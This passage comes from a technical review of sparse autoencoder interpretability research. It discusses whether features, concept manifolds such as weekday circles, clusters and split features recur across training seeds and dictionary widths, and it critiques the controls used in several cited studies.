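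The SAE's reconstruction error still contained the true directions. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points on which exactly one unstable feature was active and added that feature's contribution back to the error. If the SAE has learned the generic directions correctly, the resulting vector is close to one of the 20 directions in the plane. They grouped these vectors into 20 clusters and used the cluster centres as decoder directions, which substantially improved the match with the true directions. The procedure requires knowing the number of directions in advance, and it did not improve reconstruction after they retrained the encoder, so they present it as a diagnostic rather than a training method.

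They write that their results support basis ambiguity as one mechanism of seed dependence but do not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### Concepts that lie on curves

The synthetic model assumes that directions share a plane. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave a reason why a language model would arrange concepts that way. They called a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, in which case they split into two one-dimensional features, but a position on a circle can't be split because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

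They also explained why an SAE would use many features for one such plane. Two features could span the plane, but both would usually have to be active, which reduces sparsity. With many features pointing in different directions within the plane, one or two nearby features are enough for each input. Those features have high cosine similarity with their neighbours, so a search for groups of similar decoder directions should find them.

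Engels and colleagues ran that search on SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They reconstructed the activations from each group's features alone and viewed the result in two dimensions. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order in one group, and the months and the years of the twentieth century did the same in two others. Among 1,000 groups ranked by a measure of irreducibility, the group for days came 9th, the one for months 28th and the one for years 15th. The researchers found few other interpretable examples, and were unsure whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

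The plane that an SAE found for weekdays also affected the model's answers. In Mistral 7B, they replaced the position on the circle while the model answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. At layer 8, where they had trained the SAE, its plane worked slightly less well than a plane fitted directly to the prompts. When they used each plane at layer 6, the fitted plane had almost no effect, while the SAE's plane still worked well. They used only one SAE per layer, so their results don't show whether another seed would give the same plane. By their argument, it should if the SAE is wide enough and the concept common enough.

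The number of features an SAE uses to represent a curve depends on the shape of the data. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points of a circle. With more features, the SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs, which the paper calls tiling, and the loss fell slightly each time. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, tiling stopped and the loss levelled off early. This second result is relevant to weekdays because Engels and colleagues found that the weekday circles vary in radius and are better thought of as cones. Michaud and colleagues did not settle whether SAEs on real models tile in this way.

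### Capture, shattering and dilution

"Manifold" is the usual term for a smooth curve or surface, and a concept manifold is one whose points represent the values of a concept, such as temperatures. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of features reconstructs every point, with about as many features as the surrounding subspace has dimensions.
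- Shattering: each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, and the stretches hardly overlap.
- Dilution: several features are active at each point, and the sets overlap from point to point, so the manifold takes up many more features than its subspace has dimensions.

There is a proof that a dictionary can capture a manifold in a $k$-dimensional subspace if $k$ of its features span that subspace, reconstruction is good and no two features have a cosine larger than $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. For a plane, the limit is 1/3, which three directions at 120° to each other exceed, with cosines of −0.5. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that can use negative weights. A real SAE cannot, so it needs at least three features to cover a whole plane, and the theorem does not settle what trained SAEs do.

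In a synthetic test, each data point was the sum of points from four of 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active features. With fewer, they shattered the manifolds, and with many more, they diluted them. The sparsity level may therefore change which features return under another seed, even if the manifolds stay the same.

Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs were diluted. They trained several types on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well a limited number of features could reconstruct each known manifold. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions in the manifold's subspace. For the manifold of years, most SAEs had some features that fired for a particular last digit and others that indicated the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the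 same work, describes a temperature curve where a feature for cold weather fires at one end and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other.

Bhalla and colleagues compared types of SAE, rather than seeds, to see whether different features can represent the same manifold. Decoder directions aligned only weakly between types, as did activations on random text, but activations on inputs from a single manifold aligned strongly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SAEs preserve the geometric structure but not the individual features.

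That conclusion needs a stronger control. As they note, an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry of its inputs. On prompts that differ mainly in temperature, any such SAE's activations must vary with temperature, so some alignment is guaranteed. An SAE with random decoder directions and equally good reconstruction on those prompts would show how much alignment to expect from reconstruction alone.

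### What each arrangement predicts for a second seed

The subspace around a concept should recur in all of these arrangements, but they make different predictions about its features.

| Arrangement | Directions in a second run | Inputs that activate the closest feature |
|---|---|---|
| A small group captures an evenly filled subspace | can turn freely within it | may differ greatly |
| Many features tile a curve | close to a direction from the first run | overlap, but shifted along the curve |
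| One feature for each of several separate states | the same | the same |

If eight features are evenly spaced around a circle, every direction in a second run lies within 22.5° of one in the first, a cosine of at least 0.92. The features would count as stable even if each run placed them arbitrarily, and the shift would appear only in their activations. Dense tiling of a simple curve therefore cannot explain features that fail to match. Manifold features that do fail to match would have to be few, lie in a higher-dimensional subspace or mix in other concepts, as they can under dilution. Arbitrary tiling could contribute to the higher return rate of crowded features, but Lim and colleagues found close agreement between the activations of crowded features and their matches, which suggests that most are not placed arbitrarily.

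The days of the week may not be an ambiguous case. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the positions between neighbouring days carry meaning in a model. At layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, they moved a weekday's activation steadily around the ring. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. In about 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them. Different contexts shifted the seven clusters together but did not rotate them.

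Engels and colleagues reported that "very early" and "very late" move a weekday towards its neighbours, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but for clock times they were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving along the ring also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Bhalla and colleagues, however, saw smooth changes in output when they moved between days at layer 19. The layer may explain part of the difference, since Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother response when intervening at layer 28.

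If weekdays are seven separate states, an SAE with enough features should learn one for each day, as in the seven-direction example above, and different seeds should produce similar features. The weekday features that Bhalla and colleagues plotted were selective for single days. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, so temperature or age may behave differently.

None of these manifold studies compares the features that different seeds learn for one concept in a language model, but most of the materials for such a test exist. Engels and colleagues found their GPT-2 circles at layer 7, nominally the same layer on which Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs. For each SAE, one could collect the features that fire on weekdays and record their angles in the weekday plane. If the angles clustered at the same seven values in every run, the directions would be as reproducible as the plane,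 but if they were spread evenly around it, only the plane would recur.

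## Clusters and large-scale arrangement of features

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by examining clusters of related features one at a time. A cluster can lose some features and still be recognisable, so broad clusters might recur across seeds more reliably than single features, as Barez and colleagues tentatively suggest. But many published clusters come from a single dictionary, and broad clusters can agree between runs for purely statistical reasons.

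### Ways to find clusters

The simplest method, k-means, starts with $k$ centres and assigns every decoder direction to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members, called the centroid, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It always returns $k$ clusters, even when the directions are random.

HDBSCAN groups features that lie in regions denser than their surroundings and labels all other features as noise. The user chooses settings such as the minimum cluster size, but not the number of clusters.

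k-subspace clustering represents each cluster by a plane or higher-dimensional subspace instead of a centre, so a cluster can contain directions that are far apart. For example, three directions 120° apart in one plane would form a single cluster.

Features can also be clustered by their activations. Spectral clustering uses a table of similarities between features, such as how often each pair fires in the same text, and groups the features so that most of the strong similarities fall within clusters. It uses the decoder directions only if the similarities are cosines between them.

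### Separating the seed from the clustering method

A clustering method can give different answers on identical data. Suppose k-means has to divide the four corners of a square into two clusters. Separating left from right is as good as separating top from bottom, so the result depends on where the centres start. Disagreement between clusters from two SAE seeds can therefore come from the clustering method as well as from the dictionaries. Suppose clusterings of the two dictionaries have an agreement score of 0.57. If repeated clusterings of one dictionary score 0.60, changing the SAE seed made almost no difference, but if they score 0.95, it reduced agreement substantially.

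UMAP maps have a similar problem because they also depend on a random seed, and the distances between groups on them are unreliable. A map of one dictionary can suggest that clusters exist, but it cannot show whether another run would produce them. Some researchers reduce the directions with UMAP before clustering them, which adds UMAP's randomness to the clustering method's.

There are two main ways to link clusters across dictionaries. One is to match individual features, then check whether features that share a cluster in one dictionary also share one in the other. This leaves out every unmatched feature. The other is to compare cluster centroids, which requires no matched features but gives less information about which features belong together.

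### Parallelograms

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for structure at three scales in the language model Gemma 2 2B and its SAEs. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms, such as the one formed if the same vector leads from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". They used k-means to cluster the differences between pairs of decoder directions and found mostly noise.

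Li and colleagues then looked at the model's activations for pairs of words with known relations. The differences between the words' activations mainly reflected word length, which obscured the relations. They removed such effects with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate labelled groups, and the parallelograms became much clearer. Because this method uses the labels, some of the improvement comes from the method itself. The clear parallelograms are also between activations, not SAE features, so they don't provide a feature parallelogram to look for in a second run.

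Parallelograms of decoder directions can be badly distorted under a new seed even when all four features would easily count as matches. Suppose four features form a perfect parallelogram, with neighbouring corners at a cosine of 0.5, and each feature's counterpart under another seed has a cosine of 0.9 to the original. If the four features move independently, the cosine between opposite sides falls from 1 to about 0.68.

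### Lobes of features that fire together

At a larger scale, Li and colleagues asked whether features that fire in the same texts also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features of a 16,000-feature SAE at layer 12 fired in each block of 256 tokens. For two features, let $m_{11}$ be the number of blocks in which both fire, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither does, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one does. The phi coefficient is

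$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}} ,$$

the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks, they would share about 10 blocks by chance, which gives a phi of 0. Sharing 50 blocks gives 0.44.

Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to these coefficients and called the resulting clusters lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two clusters, one lobe was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe mainly split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe also appeared with four other measures of co-occurrence, so it does not depend on the choice of phi.

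The lobes also occupy different parts of the space of decoder directions. Li and colleagues clustered the same features by cosine similarity and found that the cluster labels agreed with the lobe labels more than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its decoder direction beat one trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance but do not measure how strong the relation is, because with 16,000 features even a weak relation can be many standard deviations from zero.

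The division between code and English would probably recur under another seed because it comes from the documents. Any dictionary with some features for code and others for English prose should show it. The lobes are less certain to lie in the same places. Researchers could test this by training the classifier on the directions of one SAE and applying it to another, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for unstable features.

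### The shape of the whole dictionary

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated the decoder directions as a cloud of points and measured its variance along its main axes. The variances fell roughly as a power of the axis's rank, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24, whereas a cloud equally wide in all directions would have nearly equal variances. At these rates, the hundredth axis would have about 11% of the variance of the first at layer 12 and about a third at the other two layers.

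They also compared the cloud with a Gaussian distribution of the same covariance, which has no clusters, and found that the features were more clustered. However, they computed the Gaussian's score from an exact formula, while the features' score is an estimate based on distances between neighbours. Such estimates can be biased in the 100 dimensions used here, so a fairer baseline would apply the same estimator to simulated Gaussian points.

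Li and colleagues do not report results from a second seed or width for the parallelograms, the lobes or the shape of the cloud. Researchers could use the public Gemma Scope collection to compare widths but not seeds, because every SAE in it started from the same seed.

### Dense clusters found with HDBSCAN

*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, a blog post signed Team Steer, describes much smaller clusters. The team ran HDBSCAN directly on the decoder directions of SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and used UMAP only to plot the results.

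Many of the clusters are easy to name. One at layer 0 of GPT-2 has 17 features for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Another, at layer 5, contains features for days of the week and one for "yesterday". At layer 8, a cluster of 11 features concerns recipes, although the automatic descriptions of some of its members mention only punctuation or numbers.

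These clusters cover a small part of most dictionaries. HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of features as noise at every layer of Gemma. Its best result in GPT-2 was at layer 4, where it placed about 35% of features in clusters. The team told a reader that k-means and agglomerative clustering had given mixed results.

The post reports no second seed or width. It notes that the maps of some neighbouring layers, such as layers 1 to 3 of GPT-2, look alike even though each layer has its own SAE. But the team judged this by eye, and neighbouring layers have similar activations. Indirect evidence suggests that these clusters would be fairly reproducible, since HDBSCAN selects crowded regions and Lim and colleagues found that crowded features return more often. If the clusters did recur, it would be partly because HDBSCAN had selected features that were likely to return individually.

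### Clusters that might represent probabilities

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for clusters that form a simplex, which is a triangle or its equivalent in another number of dimensions. A model could use a simplex to represent its uncertainty, with each corner standing for a possible state and each point inside for a mixture of states. Small transformers trained on sequences from simple random processes form such shapes. Levinson applied k-subspace clustering to the 16,384 features of one Gemma 2 9B SAE, then fitted a simplex to what each cluster contributed to the activations.

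Levinson ran the clustering once with 512 clusters and once with 768. Both runs used the same dictionary, so comparing them tests the effect of the number of clusters, not of a new seed or width. Of the 13 clusters selected for further study, eight came from the first run and five from the second. Both runs produced a cluster labelled grammatical person and another labelled syntactic complexity, but labels this broad could describe different sets of features.

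As a control, Levinson divided the features at random into clusters of the same sizes. Three of these random clusters passed the geometric screening, compared with 13 real ones. If real and random clusters were equally likely to pass, the chance of a result this favourable to the real ones would be about 1%. That calculation treats the 16 passing clusters as independent, although the same features went into both runs.

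Features that tile a region can also produce a simplex-like shape. Levinson therefore tested whether position within the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the cluster's best single feature did. Five of the 13 real clusters passed on at least one of two samples, and none of the three random clusters did. According to one caption, a random cluster passed, but the table below it shows none. With only three random clusters, this contrast is weak. If the five passes were distributed by chance among the 16 clusters, all three random clusters would fail about 29% of the time.

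The control suggests that grouping features by direction finds more structure than grouping them at random. It does not show whether another SAE would yield the same clusters.

### Clusters across seeds in CLIP

*Beyond SAEs* directly compares clusters between seeds, using SAEs on the vision model CLIP. It trains each method three times, and the seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, so a shared data order cannot raise agreement. It uses one run as the reference and measures two kinds of agreement.

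To compare cluster sizes, the paper assigned each feature of another run to the nearest centroid of the reference run, counted the features in each cluster, and computed the rank correlation between the two runs' counts. To compare cluster positions, it clustered each run separately with k-means, paired the centroids one to one, and measured their cosine similarity. It compared this similarity with that between repeated k-means runs on the reference dictionary. A normalised score of 1 means that a new SAE seed causes no more disagreement than restarting k-means, but the centroids may still differ.

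The centroid scores for ConSDL, the study's encoder-free method, were:

| Features per cluster | Normalised centroid agreement |
|---|---|
| 192 | 1 |
| 48 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.88 |

In dictionaries of 12,288 features with about 128 active at a time, the rank correlation of cluster sizes was 0.95 for ConSDL and 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of one dictionary to each reconstruct the input on their own. The low correlation for Matryoshka SAEs is weak evidence about ordinary SAEs such as ReLU and TopK, because their matched features were much less similar in the same setting. Matryoshka SAEs had an average cosine of 0.27 between matched features, the lowest of the seven methods, compared with 0.53 for ReLU, 0.56 for TopK and 0.78 for ConSDL.

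Most individual ConSDL features recur across runs, so the ConSDL result also does not show that clusters are more stable than their members. About 9,000 of the 12,288 features had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 with their matches in the other two runs. ReLU and TopK SAEs would be a better test because far fewer of their features recur. The study plots centroid agreement for each method, and ConSDL is highest throughout. The gap between methods widens as clusters become smaller, so the other SAEs come closest to ConSDL on broad clusters, as the common view predicts.

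The study also clustered inputs instead of features. It grouped the patches of one image by which ConSDL features were active on them and compared the groupings between seeds with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The three comparisons gave 0.97 to 0.98 for the image and 0.65 to 0.83 for a passage of text in Pythia-160M. High agreement is less surprising for inputs than for features because all three SAEs reconstruct the same activations, so patches that the network represents very differently should end up in different groups under any seed.

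### Why broad clusters agree more than small ones

Averaging alone can make broad clusters look more stable. Consider cluster sizes first. Suppose the clusters are fixed regions of the space and two dictionaries place their features independently, following the same distribution. Let $n$ be the average number of features per region, and let the expected number vary between regions with a standard deviation of $s$ times $n$. Random variation adds a variance of about $n$ to each count, so the correlation between the sizes in the two dictionaries is

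$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1/n} .$$

It approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even though no feature in one dictionary has a true counterpart in the other.

Centroids behave similarly. Suppose a cluster has $n$ members with an average pairwise cosine of $\rho$, and each returns with cosine $c$ to its original, moving independently of the others. The independent movements largely cancel in the average. The cosine between the old and new centroids is about

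$$\sqrt{\frac{c^2\,(1-\rho+n\rho)}{c^2\,(1-\rho+n\rho)+1-c^2}} .$$

The table uses $s = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$ as illustrative values, and $c = 0.56$, the average for TopK SAEs in CLIP.

| Features per cluster | Correlation of cluster sizes with independently placed features | Cosine of centroids with independently moving features |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
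| 3 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Small clusters are usually tighter than broad ones, which would raise the lower centroid values somewhat. Even so, groups of 192 features can have nearly identical centroids when the individual features match poorly. Broad clusters can therefore be more stable than single features without the features moving together or the same groups of concepts reappearing.

A stricter test would remove every feature with a match at 0.7 and cluster the rest. If the centroids of these clusters agreed more closely than they would if the features moved independently, the clusters would contain reproducible structure that matching single features misses.

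### How much follows from the shape of the activations

The calculation for cluster sizes assumes that two dictionaries follow the same distribution. Training on the same activations could be enough to make this true. If a cloud of directions is much longer along one axis than the others, k-means with two clusters will cut it across that axis in every run, even if the cloud has no separate groups. A stable partition can therefore reflect only uneven covariance.

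The overall shape of the feature cloud seems to recur across seeds, at least in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, where the main axes from one seed fitted another seed's features nearly as well as that seed's own axes did. Li and colleagues found that variance falls off much more steeply across the axes for decoder directions than for activations, so the shape is not simply a copy of the activations' covariance. The covariance could still determine the shape, if training on the same unevenly spread activations produces a dictionary with the same uneven spread each time.

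Training SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the activations would show how much cluster agreement arises from covariance alone. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* used such a control for single features, and almost none of the resulting features could substitute for a real one. That result may not extend to clusters, because cluster agreement requires only that features fall in roughly the same regions.

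The Matryoshka SAEs provide some evidence that activation covariance alone does not make cluster sizes reproducible. They were trained on the same CLIP activations as ConSDL, yet their cluster sizes correlated at only 0.22. However, their average matched cosine was 0.27, only about twice the roughly 0.14 expected by chance for the best match in a dictionary of this size. If many of their directions stayed close to random, they would fill the space fairly evenly, and most differences in cluster size would be due to chance. ConSDL's directions may follow the shape of the activations more closely, which would raise its cluster-size correlation even if the clusters themselves were not reproducible.

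## Feature splitting and persistence across dictionary sizes

A wider dictionary has more directions than a narrower one, so it must contain some features that the narrower one lacks. The narrower dictionary's features might persist in the wider one while new features appear elsewhere, or each might split into several more specific features nearby. If they split, one-to-one matching would count the original features as lost, even though the wider dictionary covers the same region more densely.

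### Early descriptions of splitting

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trace the idea of feature splitting to 2023, when researchers at Anthropic compared dictionaries of several widths for a one-layer language model. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three, which fired on letters, on digits and on base64 text that encodes ordinary characters. The researchers conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return a set of "true features", and that narrower dictionaries represent the same concepts less specifically.

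*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report that Anthropic first released in 2024, describes the same pattern in the much larger model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In the largest dictionary, features for Alcatraz, the Presidio and other places in San Francisco lie near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, which splits into two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. The evidence for splitting is that these features point in similar directions and have related meanings.

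Other features had no such ancestor. The two wider dictionaries contained a group of earthquake features, but the narrowest had nothing related in that region. Whether a concept got its own feature depended largely on how often it occurred. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance of having a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By that measure, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Even the widest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all.

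### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether a wide dictionary contains information that a narrow one lacks or only describes the same information in finer detail. They trained eight SAEs, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on GPT-2's layer 8 residual stream and moved features between them, a method they called stitching.

Suppose the narrow SAE leaves an error $r = h - \hat{h}$ on some activation, and we add a feature from the wide SAE with activation $z$ and direction $e$. The squared error becomes

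$$\lVert r - z\,e \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 - 2z\,(r \cdot e) + z^2 .$$

The error falls only if $r \cdot e$ exceeds $z/2$, meaning the narrow SAE missed more than half of what the feature contributes. If the narrow SAE already reconstructs that part of the activation, $r \cdot e$ is near zero and the error rises by about $z^2$, because the stitched SAE adds the same contribution twice.

Testing every combination of features this way would take too much compute, so they looked for a shortcut. They added each feature of the 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature SAE on its own and compared the change in error with the feature's highest cosine to any narrow feature. Features below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and features above it tended to raise it. They therefore classify a wide feature as novel if

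$$\max_j\; e_i^{\text{wide}} \cdot e_j^{\text{narrow}} < 0.7 ,$$

and otherwise as a reconstruction feature, which can replace something the narrow SAE already has. For two public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the dividing line was 0.4. A feature whose best cosine is 0.5 would therefore be redundant in Gemma and new in GPT-2, which is a reason to doubt that one threshold has the same meaning in every model.

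By this rule, 657 of the wide SAE's 1,536 features are novel. The other 879 outnumber the narrow SAE's 768 features, so at least 111 of them must have the same closest narrow feature as another, as splitting would produce. Adding all the novel features to the narrow SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The wide SAE's error is 18% lower than the narrow SAE's (2.22 against 2.72), so novel features account for roughly half of the improvement.

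One feature in the wide dictionary fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the narrow dictionary have cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. The narrow SAE's error is higher than the wide SAE's by 0.77 on inputs where the feature is active and by 0.48 on other inputs.

To exchange the reconstruction features, Leask and colleagues linked each wide feature to every narrow feature whose similarity to it exceeded the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. A group with one narrow and two wide features is an ordinary split. In other groups, one wide feature was close to several narrow ones, which splitting alone does not explain. The swaps usually reduced the number of active features. In the main experiment they also improved reconstruction on average, although according to an appendix caption, swaps generally raised the error. The researchers could move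 from 768 features to 12,288 in steps by adding novel features and then swapping groups.

Separate training runs could account for part of the mismatch between two widths, but probably only a small part in this case. Between GPT-2 SAEs of equal width, 94% of features had a match at a threshold of 0.7, but only 57% of features in the 1,536-feature dictionary had a match in the 768-feature dictionary.

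### Breaking decoder directions into parts

Some features in the wide SAE resembled several features in the narrow one, which suggested that the wide SAE had combined concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, while an SAE with nine can have one for each combination. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, but the second is sparser because it uses one active feature per input instead of two. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, the combined feature also lowers an L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41. Training can therefore favour combinations even if colour and shape are independent.

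They looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. Theirs had 2,304 features and rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from four of them on average. The direction of a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for:

- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
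- words that start with a capital E.

A feature for rugby combined parts for sports, words starting with R and references to Ireland, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Many of the parts were also close to features of an ordinary narrow SAE, with 3,072 features, trained on the same layer. Replacing each part with the nearest direction from a narrow SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

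The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, or a cosine of roughly 0.74 between a direction and its reconstruction. By comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions would capture at most about 8% of a direction's squared length. But the unexplained 45% could include a component specific to Einstein, which the network might use to tell him apart from other famous scientists. A concept's direction can share components with related concepts and still be a separate unit.

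### The argument against a canonical width

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Stitching shows that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, since wider ones contain novel features. The meta-SAE suggests that features of wide dictionaries are often not atomic. If widening a dictionary makes it more complete but also adds features that combine others, no width gives all three properties. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a width to suit the task, and their benchmarks fit that advice. The accuracy of single-feature classifiers varied with width differently across datasets, while performance at removing one concept without disturbing others generally declined with width, though not steadily.

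The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence about atomicity. A drop in reconstruction error directly measures missing information, whereas a meta-SAE will find some approximate decomposition of any set of directions with shared components. The experiments cover only two models and no dictionary close in size to those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Splitting that comes from the training objective

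A feature can split clearly even when the network does not represent anything at two levels of detail. Shi and colleagues describe a case in GPT-2 where at least ten features divide up an attribute of a sentence's names that has only two values. Each feature fires on a small set of prompts with no recognisable theme, and the sets hardly overlap. The attribute has no finer levels to discover, so in this case the training objective alone favoured the split.

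*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) examined how the number of features changes with dictionary size on a task where the number of meaningful features has a known limit. Its networks, with 64 hidden neurons, learned to tell whether small groups of bits contained an odd number of ones. As the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the number of neurons, the feature count levelled off with an L1 penalty of 0.1 or somewhat more, but kept rising with a penalty of 0.01. With a penalty of 10, hardly any features survived.

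A weak sparsity penalty lets an SAE use surplus features that add nothing, while a strong one rewards it for merging concepts that occur together, as in the blue-square argument. These effects don't contradict each other, and a series of widths at one fixed penalty could show either.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies, so a split does not show that the network lacks the broad concept.

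### A theory in which common features persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the opposite assumption, that a network does have a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation is exactly

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the $M$ columns of $A$ are the atoms' directions, and $z(x)$ gives their strengths, which are never negative and of which at most $K$ are nonzero on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable. Formally, there is a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Applied to two atoms, this means that their cosine cannot exceed $1 - \gamma^2$, so tight clusters of atoms are possible only if $\gamma$ is small.

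Their uniqueness theorem needs one more condition, called richness. Every set of $K$ atoms must occur together, with strengths varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the combinations. Now take any other dictionary that meets the same kind of distinctness condition and represents every activation exactly, with $m$ features of which at most $k$ are active. It must be identical to the atoms, apart from their order, if any one of these holds:

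- $m = M$ and $k = K$
- $k < K$
- $m < M$ and $k < 2K$.

So no exact dictionary of any width is sparser than the atoms, and a smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many features on some input.

The blue-square dictionary, which has nine features instead of six and needs only one per input instead of two, does not contradict the theorem because the example is not rich. Red and blue never occur together, and a blue square always contains the same amount of blue and of square. If the two strengths varied independently, blue squares would fill part of a plane, and a single direction could no longer represent them. Much of the dispute about atomic features therefore depends on how freely concepts combine in real activations, which neither study measures.

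SAEs are usually narrower than the presumed number of atoms and reconstruct only approximately, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from the most to the least common. For a dictionary of width $m$, the total for the atoms that do not fit is

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j .$$

The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers every atom with

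$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some feature points in nearly the atom's direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. A wider dictionary has a smaller $T(m)$, so it recovers the same common atoms and some rarer ones as well.

The result rests on these assumptions, in addition to the basic one about atoms:

- The learned dictionary uses the same number of active features $K$ as the network, satisfies the same distinctness condition, and has an error within a constant factor of the best possible.
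- Exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input.
- For any two atoms, the second is absent on at least a fixed share of the inputs where the first is present.
- The strengths of the active atoms vary freely, with a joint probability density that has fixed upper and lower bounds.

The third assumption excludes concepts that always occur together. Someone who never saw a tree without a pavement could use one word for both, but seeing one tree on its own would make separate words worthwhile. The assumption also excludes hierarchies, because a broad concept is present whenever a narrower one is. Peng and colleagues prove a variant of the result for hierarchies.

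The proof first matches subspaces, then individual directions. If a dictionary reconstructs well all the inputs built from one set of $K$ atoms, some $K$ of its features must span nearly the same subspace as those atoms. Each atom belongs to many such sets, and their subspaces have only that atom's direction in common, so some learned feature must lie close to it. In this theory, reproducible subspaces imply reproducible directions because concepts combine in enough different ways to determine each one's direction.

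The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th atom falls as $1/i^2$, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the width. The constant constructed in the proof also exceeds $10^{2900}$ for $K = 32$, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a practical dictionary that is narrower than the number of atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and in their simulations SAEs recovered far more atoms than the bound guarantees. The theorem is better understood as a reason to expect persistence than as a prediction of its extent.

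### Persistence from 512 to 131,072 features

To test that expectation, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, here with 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained SAEs at widths doubling from 512 to 131,072 features, then matched each dictionary one to one with every wider dictionary, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. They called a feature persistent if it had a match in every wider dictionary.

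| Width | Wider SAEs to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The rows are not directly comparable because a narrower SAE has to match more dictionaries over a larger range of widths. Still, the number of persistent Gemini features grows from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as expected from the recovery principle.

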